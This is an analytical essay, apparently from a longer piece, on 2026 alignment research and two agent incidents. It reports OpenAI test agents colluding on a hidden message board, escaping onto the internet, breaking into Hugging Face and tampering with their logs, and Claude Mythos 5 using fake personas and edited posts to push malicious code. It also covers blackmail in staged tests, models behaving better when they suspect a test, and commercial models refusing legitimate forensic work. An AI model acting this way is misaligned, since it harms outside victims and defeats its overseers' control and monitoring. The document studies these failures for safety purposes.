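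Developers would be better off if they could predict such aims before training a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, is a first attempt. The paper, which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

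For example, suppose a developer can run only 1,000 training episodes. A trick that works on only one kind of task has about 100 chances to earn a reward if the episodes cover ten kinds, but only about ten if they cover 100. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed in all 1,000 episodes either way, so variety favors that strategy over narrow tricks.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In the toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if the AI was very unlikely to reason that way at first, provided that training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability meant that the variety had to be multiplied by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

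The newer framework is a small step towards the theory of minds that Yudkowsky and Soares say the field lacks, because researchers can check its predictions on each new model. But it describes which traits training will reward, so those checks could not test for a trait that makes no difference to a model's score until the model can take over.

### Training that reduced misbehaviour

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a repair. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 models and many of their competitors would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not once models began to use tools and act on their own.

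The researchers tried the obvious repair, which was to train the model on similar temptations. They produced thousands of scenarios in which a model could reach its goal unethically, kept the responses in which it refused, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three staged tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

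| Additional training | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them and reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because its training examples look little like the tests. The user faces the dilemma in these examples, and the model only gives advice. The examples still worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations nearly identical to those in the tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour was 19 percent.

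Training directly on the temptations did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained to give advice did best there overall. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. It had been trained on the temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. After direct training, the test gave little information about how a model would behave elsewhere.

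Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. It cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned about AIs from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction. One result supports this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

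This is fairly good evidence against the strongest reading of item 26. Researchers detected a bad tendency, worked out roughly why it was there, and found training that reduced it in situations the training had not covered. But the work also includes an example of the failure Yudkowsky predicts: safety training that had worked on chat models stopped working when models gained a new ability. Anthropic could discover this and try again because the blackmail was fictional.

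A low score on these tests still doesn't show why the model behaves well. A reward-seeking model would also refuse to blackmail anyone if it expected graders to dislike blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat its graders. They found that more varied safety training helped, but van der Weij and colleagues expect this variety to favour reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' method might help to distinguish reward-seeking from good aims.

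Some repairs leave the underlying problem in place. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning could stop the reasoning from revealing misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also report, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" information about hacking seemed to hide the information rather than remove it. These findings concern cheating and knowledge in weak models, but they give some experimental support to the warning that retraining can teach concealment.

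### How far the repairs carry

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning and grew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference.

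Differences in the later training may explain much of the disagreement. In the Anthropic experiment, the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training had a different purpose and could more easily undo the documents' effect. The two companies also used different models and documents. OpenAI's result is probably more relevant to a developer who hopes that good aims will last through much more training for ability.

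Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it suggests that their best results are not yet typical, even at the company that produced them.

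The most direct measurement of whether repairs transfer between models comes from an experiment in which AIs did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents could read earlier papers, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour and improve it. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on a test they had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

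That supports the hope that AIs will speed up safety research, at least for faults that a public test can measure. It is less informative about an AI that behaves well in every available test, because the agents would have no score to improve. A model 4.7 times larger is also the same sort of system as the smaller one and has no more opportunity to take over.

Nobody knows how long such methods will keep working as AI improves. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about Christiano's Alignment Research Center, says that even people optimistic about preventing malicious behaviour expect current techniques to fail eventually. At some point, people would be unable to recognise such behaviour even if someone pointed it out. According to the essay, all these techniques could plausibly fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and probably at around the same point.

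## What happened when misbehaving AI systems were detected in 2026

Outside the laboratory, a faulty model may be fixed too late because nobody notices the fault, or because the person who notices doesn't stop the model. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during two sets of cybersecurity tests, though nobody had asked them to. The testers had to work out what was happening and shut the agents down, and the AI developers then had to decide whether to keep building stronger ones.

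### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that broke into its systems were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI used to measure its models' abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

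The dates below come from four 2026 documents. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* along with a technical report, and Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
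|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others replied, and an unauthorised message board grew up | Nothing |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Some took control of a shared software service | OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to the test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
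| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | They built a new board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face noticed and cut them off |
| 16 July | They were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
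| 19 July | They gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The alarm that led OpenAI to shut the agents down came 68 days after the first note. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alarm.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders with the help of AI models that sort through its security records. It also used AI to reconstruct over 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. AI made the defenders more capable in this case, as Barak had argued it would, though he expected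 it to help attackers too.

Luck may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators could not find out why. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood the alarm of 19 July. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. Even so, it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. OpenAI also says that agents based on a different internal model had found material the first agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so turning off the first agents would not have been enough without also removing what they left.

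### The alarms that OpenAI missed

People could stop these agents, and could have done so much earlier. Word of the late-May sighting apparently never reached the managers who needed it. On 27 June the staff on call knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash a week later did not know that it existed or what it meant. An alarm about hacking is also easy to explain away during a hacking test. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that engineers would explain away alarms.

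In early July, OpenAI treated the crash as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses it found in the service. The repair failed because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board was running. The model's agents rebuilt the board within about a day of the tests resuming. Fortune (2026) reports that they used a new method after OpenAI removed their ability to post messages in the old way.

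OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the problem. Before the incident, it used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors. It also found that giving the agents the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test.

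The public learned the details slowly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to share far more. At a security conference in early August, about two weeks after it first admitted involvement, OpenAI disclosed the months of messages between agents. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that, until METR published its findings on 26 August, people believed one or two agents had carried out the attack.

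### How 700 agents came to take part

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the second message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 included 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

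The agents had already worked out how to cheat to get the answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, except that here the agents were wrong about the scorer.

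The agents' cooperation is more worrying for anyone who hopes AIs will restrain one another. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Agents even risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

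A few refused. Some left the board after calling the activity unethical, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI reasonably cites these refusals as examples of ethical limits that still worked, but they did not stop the attack.

The large number of agents made them easier for the overseers to detect, because their activity crashed a service and set off alarms. Barak had expected that many AIs acting at once would be hard to miss. But working in large numbers also let the agents do things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

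At least 20 percent of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded, in small and obvious tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the same skill would also help them fool people, and the investigators said they might have missed more thorough tampering.

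OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the earlier behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the question of how the research model came to behave as it did. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found many errors in the agents' work but no lies, though they were not confident they would have noticed one. They still thought the agents were worth using, because they could not have read so much in the time without them.

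One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". But the agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is better evidence about reckless cheating than about an AI trying to take power.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident a few days later. It had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the models did not have to escape from anything.

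Between 25 and 28 July, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had left for them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

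On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its machines, and staff ended every run within an hour. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, but the activity had already lasted up to three days, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It admitted that in several cases harm was avoided only narrowly and that this depended on people being alert.

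The test was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic first said that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, after its own investigation, Anthropic judged the model more harshly. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

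### Saying one thing and doing another

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had understood that they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary the model had been keeping of its work and cut it off just before the point where the model submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that couldn't affect anyone, or asked it about the maintainer.

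With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With 16 added facts, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Asking this model whether an action was wrong was therefore a poor way to predict whether it would take it. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. That fits Anthropic's finding that conversational safety training was not enough for models that act on their own.

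Mythos 5's written reasoning was also unreliable. The model often used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they saw favoured the same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning". A monitor could have caught OpenAI's agents because they had often written plainly that they were doing something unauthorised, but a monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning might have found nothing wrong.

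Other misbehaviour went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while telling the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but didn't discover the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Developers can evidently learn a lot about past misbehaviour from their records, but a seven-month delay could matter more if a model were doing something worse than cheating.

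### Did Anthropic repair the fault?

Anthropic's later models did much better in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

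The model had also become much more likely to suspect that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Either a real cure or better-hidden aims could produce these figures. The 96 percent comes from a different test, but as an illustration we can apply it to 1,000 hypothetical test scenarios.

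| Explanation | Misbehaves when it suspects a test (960 scenarios) | Misbehaves when it doesn't (40 scenarios) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training cured it | 3.1%, or about 30 times | 3.1%, or about once | 31 times |
| It behaves better only when it suspects a test | 1.6%, or about 15 times | 39%, or about 16 times | 31 times |

The second model is as bad as Mythos 5 whenever it isn't suspicious, but it has the same overall score as the first model, 3.1 percent. A developer who saw only that score couldn't tell the two apart. Looking separately at the 40 scenarios where the models weren't suspicious would help a lot, because one model misbehaves in 1 of them and the other in 16.

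That comparison would be harder to make in practice. A model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down, and a model that considers the possibility may not believe it. The few scenarios that don't arouse suspicion may also be unusual, perhaps because they offer less temptation to misbehave.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos 5, never attacked the maintainer, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment might be being tested. They think this partly explains the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing made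 the newer models behave better.

A model's suspicions don't always improve its behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked partly because it had decided that its victims were simulated. A model may be more willing to harm people it believes aren't real, but it has a reason to hold back if it believes someone is checking whether it would harm them. Developers could therefore reduce attacks by teaching a model to suspect that someone is always checking.

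Such a model might also behave well in ordinary work, since some models say they are in a simulation even when people are really using them. That would help while the model was unsure whether its situation was real, but it would offer little protection in the case that worries Yudkowsky, where a model has good evidence that it could seize power and nobody could punish it afterwards.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but said the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The published figures make a partial fix plausible, but don't show how large it was.

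### Did the companies stop building?

OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and stopped training models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its security. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. Following that rule on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack.

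These measures were costly, but they fell far short of stopping AI development. OpenAI had finished GPT-6 Astra in time for AISI to include it in experiments that autumn. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not think better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents improved.

OpenAI may also have weakened one of its safeguards. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which judged whether models were too dangerous, and moved senior researchers to other teams. OpenAI denied this. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, points out that the report came just after OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. ControlAI interprets OpenAI's rules as requiring the company to halt development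 if a model reached that level.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and those internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

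Six days after the Axios report, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

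In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or at most half a day per week of delay. A small effect is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work while its other research and its competitors continue. The delay could still do more good if Anthropic used the time to find a serious fault.

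Whether the 14-day wait is long enough also depends on how quickly a company notices misbehavior. Two weeks would have been far too short for OpenAI to catch its agents, given how slowly it noticed them, but could be plenty for a company that ran monitors from the first day.

So far the companies have responded much as Yudkowsky expected. Both stopped the particular systems that misbehaved and improved their defences, but they kept building more capable AI even after hundreds of agents attacked another company without human direction. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly reply that nobody died, since he had suggested that an event such as a murder might lead to a ban.

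### Why METR still judged the risk low

In October METR published a more general assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

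METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The same limits on ability made the summer's incidents survivable. OpenAI's agents crashed a service they depended on, got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Mythos 5 could not persuade a suspicious programmer to accept its code. Overseers missed several warnings but still had weeks to recover, and the agents stayed off after the overseers finally shut them down.

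A system smarter than its overseers might make none of those mistakes. It could attract less attention, choose a goal worth the risk and prepare for attempts to shut it down. The incidents can't show whether people would stop such a system, because nobody has yet had to try, but they do give some idea of how prepared the overseers would be. In both cases agents acted for days before anyone stopped them, and OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs almost eight weeks earlier.
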